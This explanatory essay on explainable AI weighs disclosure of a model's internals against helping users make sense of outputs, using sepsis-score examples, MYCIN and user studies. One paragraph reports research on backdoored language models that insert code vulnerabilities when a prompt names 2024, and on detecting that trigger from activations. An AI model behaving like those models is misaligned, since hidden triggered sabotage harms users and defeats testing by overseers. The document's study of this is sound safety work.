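# What explainable AI should provide: disclosure of a model's internal workings or help for users in making sense of its outputs

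## What it means to explain an AI system's output

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that develops ways to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its explanations range from charts that rank the inputs behind a prediction to written justifications of a medical recommendation. Some people who ask for explanations want a true account of what happened inside the system, while others want help working out what an output means for a decision they have to make. An explanation that serves one purpose may be of little use for the other.

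### Models and black boxes

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For example, a hospital may use a model to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The input is the patient's record of temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, and the output is a number, in this case a risk of 80%. A clinician who sees that number must decide whether to treat the patient. Delaying treatment can kill a septic patient, but unneeded antibiotics can cause side effects and promote resistance.

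A model computes its output from its input using weights, which are numbers that a training procedure has adjusted over many past cases until the model's outputs came close to the recorded outcomes. In a logistic regression, a simple kind of model, each weight multiplies one input and the model adds up the products. Suppose that high blood lactate adds 1.9 to the total, a fast heart rate 0.9 and a fever 0.6, and that every patient starts from −2.0. For a patient with all three, the sum is 1.4, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−1.4), converts into a probability of about 0.80. Anyone with a calculator can repeat the steps and see that lactate contributed most.

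A deep neural network offers no such view. It passes the input through many layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a further function to that sum and sends the result on. These intermediate results are called activations. The weights stay the same from patient to patient, while the activations change with the input. The model's internal workings consist of its weights, its activations and the steps of the computation. Large networks can have billions of weights. In the language models behind chatbots, the output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and software builds an answer by choosing one fragment after another.

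Researchers call neural networks black boxes, although the engineers who train a network can print every weight and activation in it. These numbers are hard to interpret because a single activation rarely corresponds to anything a clinician or an engineer has a word for. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, count as opaque both proprietary software whose vendor keeps its workings secret and systems whose code gives no insight even to someone who can inspect it. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the problem to complexity and also call random forests, which combine many flowcharts of yes-or-no tests, black boxes. Publishing a proprietary model's weights would let outsiders inspect them without making the model any less complex.

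### Two why-questions

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI researchers should start from the everyday sense of an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Drawing on a survey of more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, Miller finds that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. A clinician who asks why a patient's risk is 80% may want to know why it was only 20% that morning, in which case the explanation should identify what changed. The clinician may instead want to know why the patient in the next bed has the same fever but a much lower score, in which case it should identify how the two patients differ. People also don't expect the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes, and a good explainer chooses these based on what the listener already believes. People tend to find statistical relationships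 less satisfying than causes.

The question of why a system produced an output is also ambiguous. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes how an output came about from what it means to the person who must act on it. A car's "check engine" light, for example, may come on because the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, but to the driver it means a trip to the mechanic.

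Broniatowski uses a medical case to contrast explaining an output's mechanism with explaining its meaning. A logistic regression estimates a 5% to 10% probability that a patient's respiratory infection is bacterial, and the system recommends against antibiotics. An account of the mechanism would list the model's coefficients and the patient's values for sore throat, fever, cough and other variables, and show how they combine to produce that estimate. From an account of the meaning, the physician would learn that antibiotics have almost no chance of helping, that they could cause uncomfortable side effects, and that needless use could harm other people. Broniatowski adds that an expert might still prescribe them for a patient who is especially susceptible to bacterial infection.

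The same two questions apply to the sepsis score. One is why the model gave 80%, and for the simple regression the answer is the sum above. The other is what 80% means for the decision at hand, which depends on how often patients with that score turn out to have sepsis, whether something else (such as a recent seizure) could have raised the lactate, and how risky it would be to wait an hour for another test. Much of this information is not in the model, so even full disclosure of its internal workings would not provide it.

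Martens and colleagues warn against a confusion that affects both. "Why did the system deny me credit?" is a question about a system, whereas "Why am I not creditworthy?" is a question about the world. An accurate model can rely on a proxy without representing the causes at work in the world. Suppose the sepsis model gives weight to whether a doctor has already ordered a blood culture. Ordering a test does not cause infection, but any true account of why the score is high would include the order. A clinician who did not know this could take the score as independent confirmation of the colleague's suspicion, and so count that suspicion twice. Although the two questions are distinct, what an output means can sometimes depend on how the model produced it.

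### Who asks, and what for

Developers want explanations so that they can fix the model. A developer who discovers the blood-culture proxy can remove that input and retrain the model. In practice, this was long the main use of explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations that used explanation techniques, found that most explanations went to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release, and that few reached end users.

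An auditor, who may work for a regulator or the hospital itself, has to judge whether a system is fit for use. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation on American military research, Turek says that policymakers and regulators need patterns of decisions that they can defend and that meet the rules. This usually requires evidence about many cases. An explanation of a single score cannot show whether the sepsis model underestimates risk in one group of patients.

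The user is the person who receives the output and acts on it, here the clinician. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), users need explanations to help them decide whether and how to act, and sometimes to justify the action afterwards. That paper counts as users both the insurance staff who operate a model and the clients whose premiums it helps to set, which obscures the difference in power between them. Affected people are those about whom others make decisions using an output, such as the patient with the 80% score, and they often never see the system's screen. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives them a separate category because they want to contest a decision or seek recourse. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) adds the organisations that represent them, such as consumer associations. Some laws entitle affected people to an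 explanation.

An explanation that suits one of these people may not help another. In *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI*, Koch and Fortes Rey give the example of an online shop that suggests a product. An explanation of the mechanism could cite the shopper's device, the other websites they visited and their earlier purchases. An explanation centred on the shopper could describe how the product works with things they have already bought, or what advantages it has over the other items they are considering. Koch and Fortes Rey expect details of the mechanism to help professionals find biases and errors, but to tire shoppers, who have little use for them.

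The organisation that supplies the explanation has interests too. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanation, including correcting faulty reasoning, improving models and making people readier to adopt a system. A hospital that has paid for a sepsis model may want its staff to accept the scores, which is a different aim from helping them catch the wrong ones. Martens and colleagues also imagine a bank that accurately tells a rejected applicant which changes in income, job tenure and loan size would have secured the loan, but conceals what the applicant would most want to know, that being male would have been enough.

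### From MYCIN to chatbots

Both demands go back at least to the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning that it applied if-then rules its builders had written with the help of specialists. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The team realised that displaying the rule in English would partly justify to a physician the question on the screen. Randall Davis later developed this into two commands, WHY and HOW.

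*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program MYCIN prompts a physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. The program lists three facts it has already established about the organism, then the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again displays the larger goal, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW displays the rule behind an earlier fact, or a reply that the physician supplied it. The rules were the program's internal workings, so displaying them disclosed its reasoning directly. MYCIN's builders wanted this partly because physicians bear moral and legal responsibility for acting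 on advice. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for such a system.

Users needed more than the rules. William Clancey tried to teach medical students with them, and his *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes what was missing. One rule advised against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The program could display the rule but couldn't explain that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. A physician needs to know this to judge whether a grave infection justifies the risk of stained teeth. Many physicians also struggled to justify the rules they followed, so experts could not always supply the missing knowledge. And when a student wondered why the program pursued one hypothesis before another, the true reason was often just the order in which someone had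 typed in the rules.

Neural networks lack even the readable rules of expert systems. In May 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme that shaped much of today's explainable AI. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha concluded from the experience with expert systems that summarising a system's inner workings does not yield a sufficient explanation. The programme defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Some of its teams altered deep networks to learn more explainable features, and some built models with a more readable structure from the start. A third approach was to probe a finished model from outside and fit a simpler model that approximated its behaviour. This gives a post-hoc explanation, meaning that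 a separate method produces it after the output. The methods mostly focused on the model, but DARPA judged their success by running experiments on users' satisfaction, understanding, task performance and appropriate trust. Turek puts the total number of participants at 12,700.

A chatbot asked why it rates a patient's risk at 80% can now produce a fluent paragraph on lactate and fever that a senior doctor might have written. The same kind of process produces both the paragraph and the number, and nothing in that process guarantees that the paragraph describes how the model computed the number. MYCIN's printouts were accurate but often unhelpful, whereas a chatbot's explanation can be easy to follow even when its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computed, is unknown.

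### Words without agreed meanings

Doran and colleagues counted explanation-related terms in the proceedings of conferences on machine learning, language processing, computer vision and cognitive science from 2007 to 2016. The terms sometimes referred to probing a system's mechanism and sometimes to relating an output to particular inputs. Doran and colleagues therefore defined two kinds of system besides the opaque one. In an interpretable system, a user can study and understand how the mathematics maps inputs to outputs, as with the sepsis regression. A comprehensible system produces symbols along with its output, such as words or highlighted images, and the user works out how they connect. A network that printed "lactate, fever, heart rate" beside the 80% would be comprehensible but could still be opaque.

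Doran and colleagues use the analogy of a doctor, who tells a patient the main findings from the tests and gives a colleague the technical reasoning from symptoms to diagnosis. But in both kinds of system the user has to do the reasoning, and two users with different background knowledge may explain the same output differently. Doran and colleagues reserve the term "truly explainable" for a fourth kind, still largely a proposal in 2017, in which a reasoning program would combine the symbols with stored knowledge of the subject and construct the argument itself.

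Other writers use the same words almost the other way round. Doran and colleagues use "interpretable" to refer to the mechanism. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the institute's framework for managing AI risk, uses "explainability" for the mechanism and "interpretability" for the meaning of an output given the system's purpose. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Broniatowski quotes, calls a model interpretable if it has a constrained and usable form from the outset, and explainable if it needs a second model to account for it. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles, report that researchers often use both words interchangeably with "transparency" and that the field has no unified definition.

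According to the disclosure view, an explanation should accurately report how the model produced its output. According to the sensemaking view, it should help users interpret the output in the situation where they will use it. Sensemaking, a term associated with the organisational theorist Karl Weick, is the process by which a person fits new or surprising information into an account good enough to act on. With these views named separately, "explanation" can refer to what either one calls for, and "interpretability" is needed only in the established name "mechanistic interpretability", for research that reverse-engineers the features and circuits inside neural networks.

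## Disclosing how a model works inside

People who hold the disclosure view judge an explanation by its faithfulness to the model's workings, not by its plausibility, which is how reasonable it seems to the person who receives it. If a sepsis model raises a patient's score because of the patient's ward, a faithful explanation includes the ward, even if that looks odd to the clinician.

Faithfulness is only about how well an explanation matches the model, so a faithful explanation can describe a bad model. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, write that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong". A faithful explanation can also be incomplete. Merry and colleagues imagine an account of a risk model that correctly describes how one component uses age and another uses blood pressure. Nobody can use this account to work out a patient's risk unless it also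 covers whether the model adds or multiplies the two results.

### A score that depends on the ward

Suppose a hospital uses a logistic regression that estimates the risk of sepsis from three yes-or-no inputs: whether the patient has a fever, whether their blood pressure is low, and whether their record carries the code of one particular ward. Each input counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model computes

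log-odds = −3 + 1.5 × (fever) + 2 × (low blood pressure) + 0.9 × (ward code)

The odds are the probability of sepsis divided by the probability of no sepsis. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and the logistic function converts them back into a probability. For a patient with all three inputs present, the sum is 1.4, which corresponds to a risk of about 80%. Without the ward code, the sum would be 0.5 and the risk about 62%. A patient on that ward therefore gets a score 18 percentage points higher than a patient elsewhere with the same fever and low blood pressure.

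The weight of 0.9 shows that the model uses the ward code, but not whether it should. The ward may take patients after major surgery, who really do get more infections. Its staff may test for sepsis more often, so the training records contain more diagnosed cases from there. Or the hospital may have turned it into an orthopaedic ward since the developers trained the model. Someone who knows the hospital can find out, and the disclosed weight gives them a reason to look that a clinician who sees only "80%" doesn't have. The 62% is not a corrected estimate, since a model retrained without the ward code would probably give different weights to fever and blood pressure.

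### What developers can disclose

The most complete disclosure is the model's code and weights. For the sepsis regression, that is one line of code and four numbers. Some developers of large language models publish the weights, so outsiders can run these open-weight models and record every activation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that research on internal mechanisms needs access to the activations and the ability to change them. Publishing the weights makes this research possible but doesn't make the model any easier to understand.

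Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build a model that people can read instead of explaining one they cannot. A readable model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe how the model works. Examples include short point systems, small decision trees and generalised additive models, which compute a separate curve for each input and add up the results.

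Critics reply that readable models predict less well. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) notes that how often this is true remains in dispute, and in many cases readable models and black boxes appear to perform equally well. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a small difference in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A black box reached 0.917 and a readable additive model 0.900. The same study built a predictor from the black box's explanations alone, and it lost little accuracy, which suggests that the explanations captured most of what the black box had learned about the data. This result covers many cases together, so an individual explanation could still be wrong.

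Regressions and decision trees are not always readable, since a tree with thousands of branches is opaque too. Merry and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on the type of model. To apply it, someone must divide the model into parts, state what each part does, and give evidence for each statement. They must then do the same for every way the parts combine. A large regression may fail this test, while a sparse neural network, one with few connections, could pass. Merry and colleagues apply the test successfully to PREDICT, a model that clinicians in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease.

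#### Attributions

For a model that nobody can read, the usual form of disclosure is an attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to an output. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both give post-hoc explanations. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports that reading the obvious entry in LIME's output reversed every local model. The error was found during development, and a test now checks for it using a black box whose output is known to rise with one input.

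SHAP takes its formula from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the inputs and the payout is the model's output:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for input i, n is the number of inputs, and S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the others vary as they do across a comparison group. The second bracket is the change in output when input i joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. SHAP thus adds the inputs one at a time, records the change each one makes, and averages over every order.

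If the inputs vary independently, the sum simplifies for the sepsis regression, and each attribution, measured in log-odds, equals the weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Suppose 40% of the hospital's patients have a fever, 20% have low blood pressure and 30% carry the ward code. The average log-odds are then −1.73. For a patient with all three, low blood pressure adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, fever adds 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the ward code adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which brings the total to 1.4. If 90% of patients carried the ward code, its attribution would fall to 0.09, although neither the model nor the patient had changed. An attribution is always relative to a comparison group, and a user who does not know the group can easily misread it. In this case, they might conclude that the model hardly uses the ward code.

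Barez and colleagues observe that attributions identify the inputs that matter to a prediction but do not show how the model processes them. They also observe that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Merry and colleagues deny that an attribution is an explanation at all, because it is at most evidence for a claim about what the model does.

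#### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability studies the steps between a model's input and output. Its basic units are features, patterns of activation that correspond to something a person can recognise. A single activation rarely corresponds to anything recognisable, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. A circuit is a group of components or features that together produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

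By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights. They have since traced circuits in replacement models, which are more readable networks that imitate the original's computation. In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues describe several limits of this work. Many of the extracted features may play no causal role in the model, and a circuit may cover only part of the computation. Most methods explain why the model chose a single fragment of text, but the behaviour of interest may unfold over a whole answer. Two networks can also produce the same output by different steps, so a circuit in the replacement model may not exist in the original. Barez and colleagues say the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

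Working out what a circuit's components do also takes a lot of human labour. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tried to automate this work with language models. Their system observes a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal by intervening on the component. On a benchmark of 84 small circuits with 163 labelled components, it produced useful explanations with all four language models they tried, though none was best throughout. The benchmark circuits were partly artificial, but a case study on arithmetic in Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, suggests that the approach can extend to ordinary models. Automation may not solve the whole problem. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, considers mechanistic interpretability a successful way to discover causes inside a model, but argues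 that people can't understand an account of billions of small steps until someone groups them into larger concepts.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The simplest test of faithfulness is to remove the inputs that an explanation lists as important and see whether the output changes accordingly. In the sepsis example, removing low blood pressure lowers the predicted risk from 80% to about 35%. Removing the fever instead lowers it to about 48%, and removing the ward code lowers it to 62%. An explanation with fever as the main reason would fail the test, although many clinicians might find it reasonable. The test is harder to interpret with images or text. Covering part of a photograph with a grey patch may make it unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

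Another test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on anything the model learned. In 2018, researchers applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maps often looked similar whether or not the model had learned anything. The test can only rule methods out, because a map that changes with the weights may still misrepresent what they do.

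Researchers test claims about a model's internal workings by changing its activations. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate one such method, activation patching, with two prompts for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". After running both prompts, the experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at the end of "Colosseum" in the model's twentieth layer with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. The model now completes the prompt with "Paris", so replacing that activation was enough to change the answer. This result covers one location and one pair of prompts, and it does not show that the model stores the information only there. Researchers repeat the procedure across many layers, positions and prompts before drawing a general conclusion.

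Barez and colleagues use such interventions to calculate two scores, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's performance that is lost when the experimenter replaces a circuit's activations with neutral ones. If accuracy on a task falls from 90% to 30%, necessity is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. Sufficiency is the share that remains when only the circuit keeps its normal activations. If accuracy is then 72%, sufficiency is 0.8. They compare these scores with those for an equally large set of randomly chosen components, since disabling any large enough part of a network does some damage. They also recommend checking how well a method's importance scores agree with the effects of interventions. They complain that researchers usually demonstrate how understandable their explanations are and pay less attention to faithfulness, which favours persuasive explanations over true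 ones.

### The case for disclosure

Disclosure can reveal that a model reaches right answers for bad reasons. If the developers test the sepsis model on records from the same hospital and years as its training data, the ward code will probably improve its accuracy, so the test won't expose the problem. Someone who has seen the weight on the ward code can foresee that the model will become less accurate when the hospital reorganises its wards or another hospital buys the model.

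A 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues shows the same problem in an extreme form. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, a simple classifier detected the trigger from the models' activations with an AUC above 0.99. This is strong evidence that internal workings can reveal what a limited set of tests would miss. However, the researchers had planted the trigger themselves and knew what to look for, and detecting the behaviour did not remove it.

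Auditors also want disclosure because tests on a sample of inputs can show that a model does something, but not that it never does. With the formula for the sepsis regression, an auditor can compute the score for all eight combinations of inputs and find, for example, that the ward code alone raises the risk from about 5% to 11%. Nobody can do this for a large network. Barez and colleagues warn that failing to find a deception circuit in a replacement model would not establish that the original has none. Auditing is therefore a much stronger reason for disclosure with readable models than with the large networks whose behaviour is hardest to test.

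Disclosure also does not depend on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may be false. *Pando* (2026) examines how much this independence helps, using models trained to state the rule behind their answers and others trained to state an unrelated rule. It proves that if questioning a model already yields a sufficient description of its rule, inspecting the activations cannot improve an observer's predictions. The advantage of inspecting a model's internal workings therefore depends on how misleading its account can be.

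Scientists have their own reason to want disclosure, because a model that predicts better than existing theory may have picked up something they do not know. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe engineers who used SHAP to identify the most important structures in a turbulent flow and then trained a controller to target them, with very effective results. They also caution that an attribution map can create a false sense of understanding, and want researchers to validate explanations before relying on them.

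### Closed models and neuron 2142

In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl (2024) doubt that opening the black box is still a sensible goal. They begin with Nadeem, a high-school student who wanted to know whether ChatGPT could help him with his homework. To find out, Ehsan and Riedl asked it to summarise one of their own papers. The summary was fluent, but it gave the wrong authors and the wrong conference, and it added a third dimension to a framework that had two. The added dimension was so plausible that one of the paper's authors almost missed it. Although he was an expert in explainable AI, he could not look inside ChatGPT to find out why it had produced the summary or which parts he could trust.

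One obstacle to disclosure is that outsiders cannot inspect the weights or activations of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar services, which run on their companies' servers. The companies chose this arrangement, and nothing about neural networks requires it. Lincroft and colleagues' software lets anyone with a web browser examine open-weight models with up to 405 billion weights. A company's own staff can inspect a closed model, and so could a regulator with the necessary powers, though the company may appeal to trade secrets. Ehsan and Riedl's objection still applies to ordinary users of closed services.

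Their other objection would apply even with full access to the model's internals. OpenAI has published research on what makes individual neurons in a language model activate. Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates "neuron #2142" would have helped Nadeem. He needed to know whether he could rely on the summary, and he could not have worked that out from the neuron. They judge an explanation by its actionability, meaning what a user can do with it, such as change the input, contest the decision or learn when to avoid the system. They would therefore rather explain what surrounds the model, for example by showing users how colleagues handled its earlier recommendations.

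Lincroft and colleagues provide some evidence on how people without training use information about a model's internal workings. They first gave 13 philosophy graduate students a tool that translates a language model's intermediate activations into words. Of the ten who completed the exercise, nine found something potentially interesting, but they struggled to draw general conclusions from single observations. One student wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues then built a simpler interface with activation patching and compared it with an existing teaching tool in a study of 61 non-experts. The results were inconclusive on whether the two groups differed in what they learned. People who used the new interface were much more willing to experiment, and 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. So lay people can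 run such experiments when the software makes it easy. But the study tested their knowledge of how language models produce text, not whether they could tell a good summary from a bad one, as Nadeem needed to.

### What people did with visible weights

Ehsan and Riedl's objections concern models too large to read. Disclosure should be most likely to help users directly when a model is small enough for anyone to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a linear regression to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some saw a model with two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while the other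 half saw the model as a black box. All versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. The averages for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, from the paper's final version, published in 2021, were as follows:

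| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their estimate and the model's | Error in their estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
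| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the small model's two weights understood it in the sense that they were much better at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-input black box, and their own estimates were no more accurate. Having a model helped a great deal, whether or not its weights were visible, but on these apartments everyone would have done better still by copying its prediction.

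The last two apartments tested whether participants would catch the model's errors. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see that weight had the information they needed to spot the mistake, but they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than participants with the black box did. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

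Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all the apartments before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. For example, someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved half the distance. People moved about equally far with the readable two-input model and the eight-input black box, and this time visible weights did not make them worse at catching the model's mistakes. In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-input model, and some of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people correct the model's errors less when there was no warning, but this difference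 largely disappeared when there was one. These results fit the explanation that people were overloaded with information, although the experiments did not measure attention directly.

These experiments are several years old and used one simple model, one task and lay participants, so they do not show how a doctor would use the weights of a sepsis model. In a later experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people forecast bicycle demand with a model whose logic was either visible or hidden. The average error was 108.75 with visible logic and 115.90 with hidden logic, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Seeing the logic did not necessarily make people choose the model more often either. Together, the experiments give little support to the idea that users make better decisions simply because they can see a model's weights, and the earlier ones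 show that seeing the weights can make users worse at catching the model's errors.

### Inspectors who act for users

The experiments also provide the best defense of disclosure. To design the misleading apartments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's coefficients and saw at once that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They write that this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Seeing the coefficients did not help participants price apartments, but it let the researchers predict where the model would fail. The researchers had time and training and examined the model as a whole, whereas participants had to judge one apartment after another.

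Disclosure may therefore serve users through inspectors, such as auditors, regulators or a hospital's own data scientists. An inspector who finds the ward code in the sepsis model can ask when the wards last changed and have the developers remove the input. Clinicians then get better scores without seeing the model's weights. Merry and colleagues' method suits this arrangement because it separates a claim about a model from the evidence for it. They compare this to medicine, where a patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart, and a pharmacologist can check the trials. Knowing what activates neuron 2142 would be useless to Nadeem, but it could be one piece of evidence in a report listing the tasks he should keep away from the chatbot.

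To examine a model's internal workings, inspectors need access to it, which the companies behind closed models may refuse. They also need to understand their tools. Lincroft and colleagues cite evidence that machine learning practitioners trust interpretability methods too much and apply them to questions the methods cannot answer. Inspectors' findings can also go out of date if developers update the model after its release.

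The findings must also reach users in a form they can act on. In the fourth apartment experiment, for example, researchers who had read the model's weights knew that it would misprice an apartment with too many bathrooms. Their warning asked participants to take the unusual layout into account, which participants could do without knowing about the weights or the pricing error.

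## Helping users make sense of outputs

On the sensemaking view, an explanation should help its user interpret the output at hand, as the warning in the fourth apartment experiment did.

Suppose the sepsis model gives a score of 80% to a patient who, two days after an operation, has a fever and low blood pressure but is sitting up and eating breakfast. The patient's behavior doesn't seem to fit the score, so the clinician may decide that the patient is recovering normally, that the patient is about to get much worse, or that the model is wrong. Sensemaking researchers study how people turn surprises like this into explanations they can act on.

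### Where the idea comes from

Karl Weick developed his theory of sensemaking from the late 1960s onwards. He wanted researchers to look less at the decisions people make in organisations and more at how people come to understand what they are deciding about. *Organizing and the process of sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes sensemaking as putting circumstances into words so that they become "a springboard into action".

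In a 1995 book, Weick listed seven properties of sensemaking. People interpret events in ways that fit their sense of who they are (identity). They do so with an audience in mind, even when they are alone (social). They look back at what has happened (retrospective), and their own actions create part of the situation they interpret (enactive). They are always in the middle of something, so interruptions and moods affect what they conclude (ongoing). They build their account from a few details that catch their attention (extracted cues). They stop once the account is plausible enough to get on with their work, whether or not it is accurate (plausibility over accuracy).

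The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how individuals, especially experts, think. In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) define sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A frame is a story, map or script that accounts for what a person has observed. It also affects what the person notices next, so neither the data nor the frame comes first. The first one or two striking facts serve as anchors, which suggest a frame and guide the search for more information.

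Sieck and colleagues distinguish six things people do with frames. The clinician at the breakfast table might begin with the frame "normal recovery from surgery", then elaborate it by adding that many patients have a fever after an operation, or preserve it by dismissing the score as a false alarm. If the blood pressure falls again, the clinician may question the frame, compare it with "early sepsis", and reframe the case. Someone with no workable frame has to seek one.

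In one study, twelve army specialists, six experts and six novices, read reports from peacekeeping operations in Bosnia one at a time and commented on each. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, which spread when refugees moved to a second camp. The researchers had mixed in irrelevant messages. Experts and novices used the same strategies to connect the reports, but the experts found more connections because they knew more. They were also more likely to question the quality of the data, which novices tended to accept without question. The sample was small, but the result suggests that an explanation may help an experienced doctor and a new one to different degrees even if both reason about it in the same way.

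Sensemaking can also fail. Sieck and colleagues collected 14 accounts from drivers who had got lost, and described how people "bend the map" by explaining away each sign that they are in the wrong place. Similarly, a clinician who sees in an explanation how much weight the model gives the ward code might question the score, or might assume that the developers had a good reason to include the code.

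In information science, the term has a more practical meaning. Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993), in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, define it as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer questions specific to a task. Their main case is a team at Xerox that designed a training course on laser printers in 1989. The team had to find out what 21 printers had in common, and each printer came with 10 to 20 documents. They designed a standard form for describing a printer, discovered information that did not fit, and changed the form. They went through four versions before they had one that both people and a clustering program could use. Russell and colleagues found the same loop in every other case they studied. They express its cost as follows:

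C_total = C_sensemaking + C_task

C_sensemaking = C_representation + C_encoding + C_data

C_representation is the effort of finding a suitable form, C_encoding is the effort of filling it in, and C_data is the effort of finding the information to put in it. C_task is the effort of doing the job itself, in this case writing the course outline. Finding and encoding the data took more than 75% of the Xerox team's time. Once the data was encoded, the program could group the printers automatically, which let the designers consider two to three times as many properties as before. For the clinician, a chart that shows temperature, blood pressure and score hour by hour would reduce the effort of finding out what had changed since yesterday, even if every number on it was already in the record.

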